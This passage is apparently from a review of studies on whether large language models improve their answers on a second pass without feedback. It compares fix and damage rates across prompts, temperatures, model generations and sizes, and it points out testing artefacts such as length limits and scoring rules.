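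(The paper prints 26.0% for the fix rate on MMLU under the critique prompt, but its own average and its stated change from the neutral prompt both imply 36.0%.)

The two rates rise and fall together on every benchmark. BoolQ shows how this can lower accuracy. Its questions are yes-or-no, so every changed answer either corrects a mistake or introduces one. Moving from the neutral to the critique prompt made Llama3-8B change an extra 32.5% of its wrong answers and an extra 31.4% of its right ones, so the extra changes hardly depended on whether the answer was right. Since 62% of the answers were right to begin with, these changes spoiled about 20 answers per hundred questions and corrected only 12.

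A critical prompt can thus make a model look better at correcting errors when it has only become more likely to change its answers. A prompt that encourages confidence makes the model more likely to keep its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Worked examples had the same effect as the prompt's wording: examples of keeping a right answer lowered the rates at which the model changed right and wrong answers, and examples of correcting a wrong answer raised both rates.

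Training could improve both rates at once. Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on a mixture of right answers to keep and wrong answers to repair. On BoolQ, the resulting model had a fix rate of 57.8% and a damage rate of 16.3%, compared with 42.8% and 24.2% after ordinary training on the same task. The trade-off therefore limits what prompting could do with these models, but a model trained differently might avoid it.

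### Neutral prompts at temperature zero

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) challenged Huang and colleagues most directly, in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who explained self-correction by reduced uncertainty.) They argued that the earlier losses came from biased prompts and a temperature above zero. Their review prompt asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer, and the last prompt told it to answer the original question based on what it had written. Neither prompt mentioned problems or improvement.

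Using this wording at temperature 0, they found that average accuracy over several benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points for all four models they tested. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a small open model. Few answers changed, which the average does not show. The next table compares the "find problems" prompt from Huang and colleagues with the neutral one, both at temperature 0.

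| Model and benchmark | Prompt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions) | Find problems | 32 | 149 | −117 |
| | Neutral | 12 | 11 | +1 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (1,319 questions) | Find problems | 17 | 9 | +8 |
| | Neutral | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA (200 questions) | Find problems | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| | Neutral | 7 | 0 | +7 |
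| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K (200 questions) | Find problems | 4 | 14 | −10 |
| | Neutral | 3 | 2 | +1 |

These counts strongly support the claim about biased prompts. On CommonsenseQA, the "find problems" wording led GPT-3.5 to change 184 more answers than the neutral wording. Picking 184 answers at random and replacing each with another random option would have made about 140 right answers wrong and corrected about 11 wrong ones. The model made 138 more right answers wrong and corrected 20 more wrong ones, which is barely better than chance and matches the blind changes in Yang and colleagues' BoolQ results.

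The evidence that the models can correct themselves is much weaker. In two of the four neutral tests, the gain was a single question. The gain of seven questions on CommonsenseQA is probably partly due to an unlucky set of first answers. GPT-4 Turbo's first answers to those 200 questions scored 81% at temperature 0 and between 84.5% and 86.5% at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At those higher temperatures, the neutral review changed accuracy by at most half a point. On the full set of 1,221 questions at temperature 0, it added half a point.

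The largest gain was GPT-3.5's rise from 31% to 47% on 100 HotpotQA questions, with supporting text supplied. Mistral-7B, a much weaker model on most of the other benchmarks, got 47% of the same questions right on its first attempt. Something in the first step, such as the answer format, had probably held GPT-3.5 back. If so, a better first prompt would have produced most of the same gain.

Temperature mattered less than wording. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness can flip the verdict a model gives when it reviews its answer. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the verdict "correct". At temperature 1 it will write the opposite verdict 30% of the time. At temperature 0.5 this falls to about 16%, and at temperature 0 it never happens. GPT-3.5 roughly followed this pattern. With the neutral prompt on CommonsenseQA, its net change went from +0.1 points at temperature 0 to −1.9 at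 temperature 1. GPT-4 Turbo was hardly affected. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its usually giving reasons first, which largely settled the verdict before it was written. GPT-3.5 tended to write the verdict first.

A two-point effect is too small to explain the 38-point fall that Huang and colleagues reported. Using the same "find problems" prompt, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points on CommonsenseQA at temperature 0 and 8.8 at temperature 1. Even at the temperature Huang and colleagues used, the loss was less than a quarter of the original. A different release of GPT-3.5 may be the reason, but Liu and colleagues' paper gives the June 2023 release in one place and a January 2024 release in another, so it is hard to be sure.

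The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both asked the same release of GPT-4 Turbo, at temperature 0, to verify its answers. On 200 GSM8K questions, Huang and colleagues found one fewer correct answer after this check, and Liu and colleagues found one more. Neither result supports a general claim that such models can or cannot correct themselves, though both fit the sceptical conclusion of Kamoi and colleagues' survey.

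### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

The tests that included both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had mixed results on whether self-correction improves with capability. If it does, GPT-4 should have gained more from a second pass than GPT-3.5, or at least lost less. Huang and colleagues tested the August 2023 GPT-4 model, and Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo.

| Change after one round (points) | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 |
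|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, "find problems" | −0.8 | −4.0 | −37.7 | −2.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, "find problems" | +0.6 | −5.0 | −9.6 | −10.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, neutral | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

On GSM8K, GPT-4 lost more accuracy than GPT-3.5 in both studies when the prompt hinted at an error. This is partly because GPT-4 started with about twenty right answers it could lose for every wrong one it could fix. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 was far more stable than GPT-3.5 in one study and about equally stable in the other.

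Yang and colleagues' results with the neutral prompt allow a better comparison because they include both rates. The break-even accuracies in the last column follow from those rates.

| Benchmark | Model | First accuracy | Fix rate | Damage rate | Net gain | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | +2.7 | 88.5% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | −1.5 | 88.2% |
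| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.3% | 20.5% | 10.4% | +0.3 | 66.3% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 49.6% | 11.6% | −2.0 | 81.0% |
| BoolQ | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.5% | 58.8% | 24.3% | +1.8 | 70.8% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5% | 40.6% | 12.2% | −1.9 | 76.9% |

Revision helped GPT-3.5 Turbo and hurt GPT-4 Turbo on all three benchmarks, so judged by net gain alone, self-correction got worse from one model to the next. But GPT-4 Turbo's break-even accuracy, the first-answer accuracy above which revision does more harm than good, was clearly higher on MMLU and BoolQ and about the same on GSM8K. On MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo fixed more than twice as large a share of its errors as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and changed almost the same share of its correct answers to wrong ones. Revision still lowered its MMLU score because its first-answer accuracy was 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, while its break-even accuracy was only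 15 points higher.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores fell by about two points on each benchmark after the second pass, slightly below what it would have scored by ignoring its first answers and starting again. Each drop is small enough that chance may have played a part, but the results don't show that the model was good at finding its own mistakes.

The tests of this period do not settle whether GPT-4 could have recognised more of its mistakes than it corrected. If a prompt hints at an error, the test partly measures how easily the model changes its answer when challenged. A neutral prompt can keep right answers intact because it leads to almost no revision. With Liu and colleagues' neutral wording, GPT-3.5 made none of its 1,024 right answers on GSM8K wrong, but it also left 283 of its 295 wrong answers unchanged.

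## Second-pass tests on models of 2025 and 2026

In tests on models from 2025 and 2026, a second pass raises accuracy more often than it did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This could reflect changes in the tests rather than an improvement in the models' ability to revise. The newer tests use harder questions, which leave more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to spoil, and some tests give the model more freedom in the second prompt than in the first.

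### Five models on four sets of questions

Stav and colleagues tested five models at temperature 0 on four sets of questions with definite answers. One set contained the logical formulas described earlier. Two sets, one open-ended and one multiple-choice, came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks that range from logic grids to recognising sarcasm. The last set contained multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after the second pass.

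| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open-ended | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple-choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
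| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain at the 5% level. The last column covers two models because Gemini 3 Pro Preview became unavailable during the study, and the figures for Humanity's Last Exam come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 cases and fell in two. Fourteen of the gains were significant, but neither of the losses was. Each cell below gives the fix rate and then the damage rate, as percentages calculated from the researchers' counts of changed answers.

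| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 50 / 6 | 74 / 0 | 68 / 0.5 | 58 / 0.7 | 100 / 0 |
| BBEH, open-ended | 15 / 24 | 14 / 24 | 22 / 7 | 24 / 25 | 9 / 0.5 |
| BBEH, multiple-choice | 12 / 35 | 20 / 38 | 11 / 8 | 27 / 23 | 25 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10 / 63 | 12 / 77 | 17 / 63 | 19 / 52 | 16 / 27 |

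Some of these rates come from very few answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had only seven wrong formulas to fix, and on Humanity's Last Exam, Mistral Large had only 19 right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

Several models gained accuracy despite spoiling a large share of their right answers. On open-ended BBEH, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed 24% of its errors and spoiled 25% of its right answers, but it gained 5 points because 62% of its first answers were wrong. At these rates, a second pass lowers accuracy if the model starts above its break-even point of 49%. Starting at 60%, it would have lost more than 5 points.

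Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained 1.4 points on the same questions, the least of the five models, but its break-even accuracy was 95%, above its starting accuracy of 81%. It also had the lowest fix and damage rates of the five, as expected if confident models rarely change their answers.

### Whether damage follows the model or the task

The strongest model in each row had the lowest damage rate or tied for it. Stronger models may be better at recognising their right answers, or the questions may just have been easier for them. Comparing cases with nearly the same first accuracy helps separate these explanations.

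| Model and task | First accuracy | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | 34.6% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open-ended | 35.3% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice | 35.0% | 38% |

The questions were about equally hard for all four models, but the highest damage rate (the share of right answers changed to wrong ones) was six times the lowest. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the difference. The kind of task matters, since Mistral Large's damage rate was 6% on formulas and 35% on multiple-choice BBEH, where its first-pass accuracy was only 7 points lower. The model matters too. On open-ended BBEH, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had first-pass accuracies within 3 points of each other, but Flash Lite's damage rate was more than three times as high.

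Difficulty still has a strong effect within a single model. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 7% of its right answers to wrong ones on open-ended BBEH and 63% on Humanity's Last Exam. Lucky guesses probably account for some of this gap. Guessing among five options gives the right answer 20% of the time, and four of the five models scored below that on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that guessed the right option has little basis for keeping it on review.

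Gemini Pro's damage rates of 0.5% on open-ended BBEH and 27% on Humanity's Last Exam come from two different models, so what looks like the clearest effect of difficulty may partly reflect the change of model. The second figure also comes from a smaller sample. Stav and colleagues left out questions that a model didn't answer, and their percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro match 161 answered questions out of 200.

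### What the second prompt allowed

Stav and colleagues checked that their review prompts added no task information or constraints that the first prompt lacked. But on BBEH, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and return just the requested answer, while the last prompt allowed it to think step by step. A model that answers better when it writes out its reasoning could improve without noticing any mistake in its first answer. The test therefore does not meet Kamoi and colleagues' requirement that revision start from the best possible first answer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would benefit less from being allowed to think step by step if it reasons before answering anyway, which may partly explain its small gains on BBEH.

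Results on individual BBEH tasks are consistent with this explanation. Averaged over the five models, the largest gains were 16 points on logic grids and 13 points on puzzles about who is lying, two of the tasks that need the most reasoning. Accuracy fell by 4 points on film recommendations, the task that needs the least. The correlation of 0.54 between gains and the amount of reasoning could therefore come partly from the change in instructions.

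The correlation of 0.65 between gains and how easily an answer can be checked is harder to explain in this way, and the models' first-pass accuracy on a task was almost unrelated to their gain. But the correlation with ease of checking was much weaker for some models. It was 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose gains were small. Logic grids, the task with the largest average gain, also scored only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking.

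The comparison is fairer on Humanity's Last Exam, because the first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gains there were between 1 and 7 points, and only those of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were significant.

### Revision in word games

The same researchers also tested models on three word games. In their version of Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. In the extreme case of indiscriminate revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. But frequent revision did not always lower the score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed 38% and improved from 1.89 to 2.07.

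Small changes in the game scores should be interpreted with caution. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word, Mistral Large kept all of its first guesses on review, but its score still fell from 0.018 to 0.003. The review cannot have caused the drop, so the scores must vary between runs even at temperature 0.

### Revision compared with more attempts

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares revision with majority voting, a comparison Stav and colleagues did not make. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and took a majority vote over the results. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6% with this method and 79.0% with a vote over eight unrevised solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.2% and 49.8%, respectively.

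Both methods vote over eight answers, but the revised version uses 104 model calls and the plain vote uses eight. Comparing revision with a vote over many more fresh answers would be a fairer test. The critiques also added little. When Bilal and colleagues removed them and kept the rewriting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 80.4%. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether revision beats voting in frontier models.

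### Reviewing a choice based on a flawed simulator

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asked thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models, including some of the newest, to choose among four designs for a system that runs language models for many users. In each problem, the models could read the code and output of a simulator that predicted how fast each design would be. The researchers had put one fault in each simulator. The fault made the simulator recommend the wrong design in only half of the problems, so a model that always followed the recommendation would score 50%.

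After choosing, the model received a second prompt to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator it considered important. The prompt included no feedback on whether the choice was right. Each model made 174 choices, three on each of 58 problems. The last column shows how often the model had read the faulty code before its first choice.

| Model | First accuracy | Corrections | New errors | Net gain (points) | Had read the faulty code |
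|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | 14 | 1 | +7.5 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.7% | 14 | 1 | +7.5 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 54.6% | 21 | 2 | +10.9 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.1% | 31 | 10 | +12.1 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.1% | 17 | 15 | +1.1 | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.9% | 8 | 3 | +2.9 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.0% | 16 | 1 | +8.6 | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 58.6% | 23 | 9 | +8.0 | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 58.6% | 10 | 3 | +4.0 | 32% |
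| Grok 4.5 | 50.0% | 2 | 0 | +1.1 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.0% | 20 | 4 | +9.2 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.4% | 3 | 0 | +1.7 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0% | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 2% |

Twelve of the thirteen models gained from the review, but the newer models did not always gain more. In the Grok and Gemini families, the gain rose with each version. It fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol and from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna.

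The Sol models look better on damage rate and fix rate than on net gain. Over the three versions, the damage rate fell from 11% to 2% and then to 0.7%, while the fix rate fell from 36% to 27% and then rose to 38%. GPT-6.1 Sol gained less than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had fewer than half as many wrong choices to correct. GPT-6 Astra fixed two thirds of its errors and changed one of 153 right choices to a wrong one, which puts its break-even accuracy at about 99%. But these figures cover repeated attempts at the same problems, and one new error is not enough to estimate a damage rate precisely.

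The review tested more than intrinsic self-correction, because the second prompt pointed to the simulator's limitations as a possible source of error and models could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the faulty code in 4% of its first turns, but in 80% of conversations by the end. Many of its 31 corrections may therefore have come from new information rather than from re-examining information it already had.

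The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are better evidence, because both models had always read the faulty code before making their first choice. In most of their first errors, they had found the fault and rejected a recommendation that was still right. On review, they often restored it. These corrections are closer to intrinsic self-correction, though the second prompt still told the models what to consider.

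Finding the fault often did not lead to a correct decision. In one problem, the simulator underestimated how much work the system could save by reusing text it had already processed. GPT-5.6 Terra found this fault on review in two separate runs. In one, it compared the effect on the leading designs and kept its original choice, which was correct. In the other, it switched to a design that benefited more from reuse without working out whether the difference was large enough to matter, and its original choice was still the best by a wide margin.

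A more specific review prompt helped with this. In two smaller experiments, Hwang and colleagues told the models to compare the fault's effect on each design before deciding. The problems came in pairs, with the simulator's recommendation right in one and wrong in the other. The number of pairs with both answers right rose from 31 to 37 out of 60 in the first experiment and from 30 to 37 in the second. A model's apparent skill at revision thus depends partly on how well the prompt explains what to check.

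The researchers did not test how well the models would have done with an independent second attempt or the same amount of extra computation. They say their results therefore don't show how well the models correct themselves in general.

### Essays, law and science problems

The gains are smaller when a good answer has to meet many requirements. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models then had up to four chances to improve their answers without feedback, and could stop when they thought no more changes were needed. The table gives the share of answers that passed for eight of the models.

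| Model | First answer | After one revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.9% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4% | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 8.5% | 7.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost about 1.5 points, while GPT-5 gained about 1.5. This difference can't be attributed to model generation alone, because GPT-5 is also a reasoning model and the earlier two are not. Nine of the eleven proprietary reasoning models gained, all by less than 3 points, compared with two of the thirteen models without reasoning training.

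The gains were small even though the models had room for much larger ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 70% of the problems at first. Its pass rate reached 75.8% when Lee and colleagues gave it the grading checklist, so it could write much better answers when told what they had to include. The mistakes it had missed were not necessarily obvious, since a good answer can still omit a point that a hidden checklist requires.

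The largest gains in a single field were in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0. This does not fit well with the view that revision works best when answers are easy to check, since a legal essay is much harder to check than a logical formula. A possible reason is that revising an essay often means adding a missing point, which rarely makes the rest of the answer wrong.

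*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, tested self-correction in five models that did not use extended reasoning. Revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342, lowering overall accuracy by 2.1 points. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised the solution for a mistake it did not contain. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often just repeated it. The researchers suggest that checking these solutions takes nearly as much knowledge as producing them, so checking loses its usual advantage of being easier.

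Results were even worse on a task that required judgement. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* asked five models, most of them from 2024, to read film reviews and predict the scores the reviewers had given. All five moved further from the true scores on their second attempt, while human raters moved closer. On multiple-choice mathematics, the models' accuracy rose or fell by less than 2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the five, rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. The researchers say that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same general pattern.

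Models may fail to correct a mistake even when they are told that their answer failed. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Other models judged the questions, so this was not an intrinsic test, and the original models then tried to replace the ones that had failed. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, since the models kept every question that had already passed. About 85% of the failed second attempts failed for the same kind of reason as the first, though some of that repetition would occur by chance if most failures were of one kind. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

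### Why the results do not form a trend line

Compared with the tests of 2023 and 2024, these results include more gains and some very low damage rates. GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K with a neutral prompt, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so for 0.5% on open-ended BBEH and GPT-6 Astra for 0.7% on the simulator problems. These three figures don't establish a downward trend, because each comes from a different task and review prompt, and Yang and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone could nearly triple a single model's damage rate.

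The change from losses to gains is even less informative, because harder questions could produce it without any improvement in how well models revise. GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.5 points on GSM8K. If it had corrected wrong answers and changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rates, but started from DeepSeek V3.1's first-pass accuracy of 35.3% on open-ended BBEH, it would have gained about 14 points, compared with DeepSeek's actual gain of 11.7.

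The old benchmarks are too easy for a clean comparison of old and new models. Lee and colleagues point out that strong models already do so well on MATH-500 that revision has little left to improve, and GPT-4 Turbo had almost as little room to improve on GSM8K. A clean comparison would give old and new models the same hard questions and prompts, ask for full reasoning from the start, and include a fresh second attempt as a baseline. None of the tests described here does all of this.

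## Comparing small and large models of the same family

Comparing Llama3 models with DeepSeek models shows little about the effect of size, because the two developers used different training data and methods. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70B fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers, while DeepSeek-67B, which is almost the same size, fixed only 3.7%. Llama3-8B fixed 44.9%. Larger models would therefore look much worse at fixing errors if we compared DeepSeek-67B with Llama3-8B, but much better if we compared Llama3-70B with DeepSeek-7B.

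A model family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar training data and methods. Comparing models within a family therefore removes many differences unrelated to size. Some differences remain, because the larger model is usually more accurate on its first attempt and the developer may also have trained it for longer.

### Three families at two sizes

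Yang and colleagues tested a small and a large chat model from each of three families, using the neutral prompt that just repeats the question. Each cell shows the fix and damage rates as percentages, with the net gain in brackets, in points.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 44.9 / 8.3 (+7.1) | 13.1 / 5.1 (+1.8) | 29.8 / 14.0 (+2.5) |
| Llama3-70B | 48.1 / 2.7 (+2.0) | 16.2 / 2.8 (+1.3) | 49.3 / 15.3 (+0.1) |
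| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.5 / 0.6 (+0.5) | 18.0 / 6.7 (+0.5) | 13.8 / 6.1 (+2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.5 / 0.1 (+0.2) | 13.5 / 1.8 (+0.8) | 41.5 / 6.1 (+10.4) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5.6 / 4.1 (−0.3) | 1.3 / 1.3 (+0.1) | 1.2 / 1.2 (−0.2) |
| DeepSeek-67B | 3.7 / 0.9 (−0.1) | 12.9 / 5.2 (+1.0) | 23.4 / 10.1 (0.0) |

On GSM8K, the fix rate depended far more on a model's family than on its size. It was 3 points higher in the larger Llama model, 7 points lower in the larger Qwen model and 2 points lower in the larger DeepSeek model, but it varied by 39 points among the three small models. The larger model had a lower damage rate in all three families.

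Yang and colleagues suggest that models in a family revise alike because they learned from similar text in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. But their fine-tuning experiment shows that later training can have an even stronger effect. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama2-7B only on examples of keeping a right answer, and another only on examples of correcting a wrong one. On BoolQ, the first copy changed about 1% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong, and the second changed about 99%. The copies had the same size and pre-training, so those factors can't explain the difference.

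Size had a much larger effect on BoolQ, where the fix rate rose by 19 to 28 points in every family. Those rates measure something slightly different because of how Yang and colleagues tested the open models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They put each possible first answer into the prompt and calculated how likely the model was to choose each option next, rather than asking it to write out a review. DeepSeek-7B repeated the answer in its prompt 98.8% of the time, whether or not it was right. DeepSeek-67B was more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

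The larger model may simply have known more of the answers. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the same as choosing the right one, so BoolQ can't measure skill at checking separately from knowledge of the subject.

Qwen2.5-72B's 10-point gain also looks less impressive next to Zhang's results for the same model. Yang and colleagues recorded a first accuracy of 65.5% on BoolQ. Zhang recorded 88.9%, and a second pass added only 0.2 points. Most of the 10-point gain therefore probably came from something that lowered first-answer accuracy in Yang and colleagues' test.

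Yang and colleagues also tested the six models on CommonsenseQA, short programming tasks, and instructions with rules that a program can check. Three families and six benchmarks give 18 comparisons between a small and a large model. The table shows how often each measure was higher or lower in the large model.

| Measure | Higher in the large model | Equal | Lower in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
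| Fix rate | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Damage rate | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Net gain | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Relative Self-correction Score | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The most consistent difference is that large models have a lower damage rate, meaning they change a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones. Four of the five exceptions come from DeepSeek, whose 7B model hardly changed any answers on those benchmarks. The lower rate doesn't prove that large models are better at recognising their right answers, because a model that ignored its first answer and solved the problem again would also spoil fewer right answers as it became more accurate. The Relative Self-correction Score, which adjusts for the accuracy of the first answers, shows no clear advantage for either size.

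### An audit of 29 open models

Zhang's audit allows a similar comparison with newer models. It covers 29 open models and three benchmarks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. A second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause.

Zhang does not analyse the results by size, but the published accuracies allow a comparison for several families. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for the smallest and largest models in five of them. The two R1 families are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1.

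| Family and sizes | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | −8.5, +0.2 | −0.8, +0.1 | 0.0, +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | −1.0, −1.1 | +25.5, +0.6 | 0.0, −1.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | −0.9, −0.2 | −12.1, +1.0 | −2.8, 0.0 |
| R1 Qwen, 7B and 32B | −3.0, −0.8 | +5.5, +3.1 | +11.2, +0.2 |
| R1 Llama, 8B and 70B | −1.8, −0.2 | +4.7, +1.6 | +0.6, not tested |

BoolQ gives the best evidence here that revision improves with size. The larger model did better in four of the five families, and in Qwen2.5 the change in accuracy after revision improved with each increase in size, from −8.5 points at 7B to −6.0 at 14B, −0.7 at 32B and +0.2 at 72B. In those four families, the larger model's first answers were also more accurate, so it had fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to damage. With the smaller model's fix and damage rates, it would have lost more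 accuracy than the smaller model did, so at least one of its rates must have been better.

The improvement may still have come from the testing procedure instead of the models. Zhang used different prompts and output settings for different models, and could check the individual answers behind only two of the GSM8K results. In one run that went badly wrong, the accuracy of Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either the model reversed most of its right answers, or many of its replies had no answer that the scoring program could read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

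The zero changes in score for the small Qwen and Llama models on Corr2Cause are also misleading. Both models scored exactly 84.77% before and after the second pass, and Qwen3-4B had the same first score. Three different models are unlikely to get the same score by reasoning through the questions. They probably gave the same answer almost every time, which scores well because one answer is right for most of the questions. If so, there was no real judgement for the second pass to improve or worsen.

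Zhang also gave 11 of the models five review instructions on BoolQ, keeping their first answers fixed. One instruction was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer and two encouraged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. As the encouragement to switch grew stronger, the extra right answers the models spoiled outnumbered the extra wrong answers they fixed. Zhang reports averages over the 11 models, so it is unclear whether larger models were less easily swayed.

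### How a length limit can hide a model's ability

The GSM8K figures for Llama 3.1 in Zhang's audit are questionable evidence that self-correction gets worse with size. The 8B model gained 25.5 points and the 70B model only 0.6, but the 8B model's first answers were unusually poor, as were those of other models in that test. Zhang recorded 21.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, while Yang and colleagues recorded 91.9% and 95.7% for the same models.

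A limit on reply length is a likely cause. Zhang allowed OLMo-3-7B only 256 tokens per reply, and a worked solution to a math problem can easily be longer. When the limit cuts off the calculation, the program may find no final answer or take a number from the middle of the working. Zhang warns that the settings varied between models, so a limit this short may not have applied to all of them.

The effect of a token limit is easier to see in Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Zhang gave it 1,024 tokens to reason and then asked for a short final answer. It ran out of tokens on 650 of the 1,319 problems in the first pass and 546 in the second. On those problems, the test measured how well the model could answer from unfinished reasoning.

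When a length limit cuts solutions short, a second pass can raise accuracy without correcting any mistake in the reasoning, because the model gets another chance to finish the calculation. The limit can also distort a comparison of sizes. If the smaller model writes longer solutions, it will lose more accuracy on the first pass and have more to recover on the second, which would make it look like the better self-corrector. The distortion would favor the larger model if the limit affected that model more.

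The scoring rule can matter as much. In Zhang's main results, Llama-3.1-70B rose from about 35.5% to 36.1% on GSM8K after revision. In a separate set of results that Zhang kept for diagnosis, it fell from the same starting accuracy to 8.3%. The 28-point difference between these two runs is larger than any difference between sizes in the table above.

### Repeated revision at two sizes

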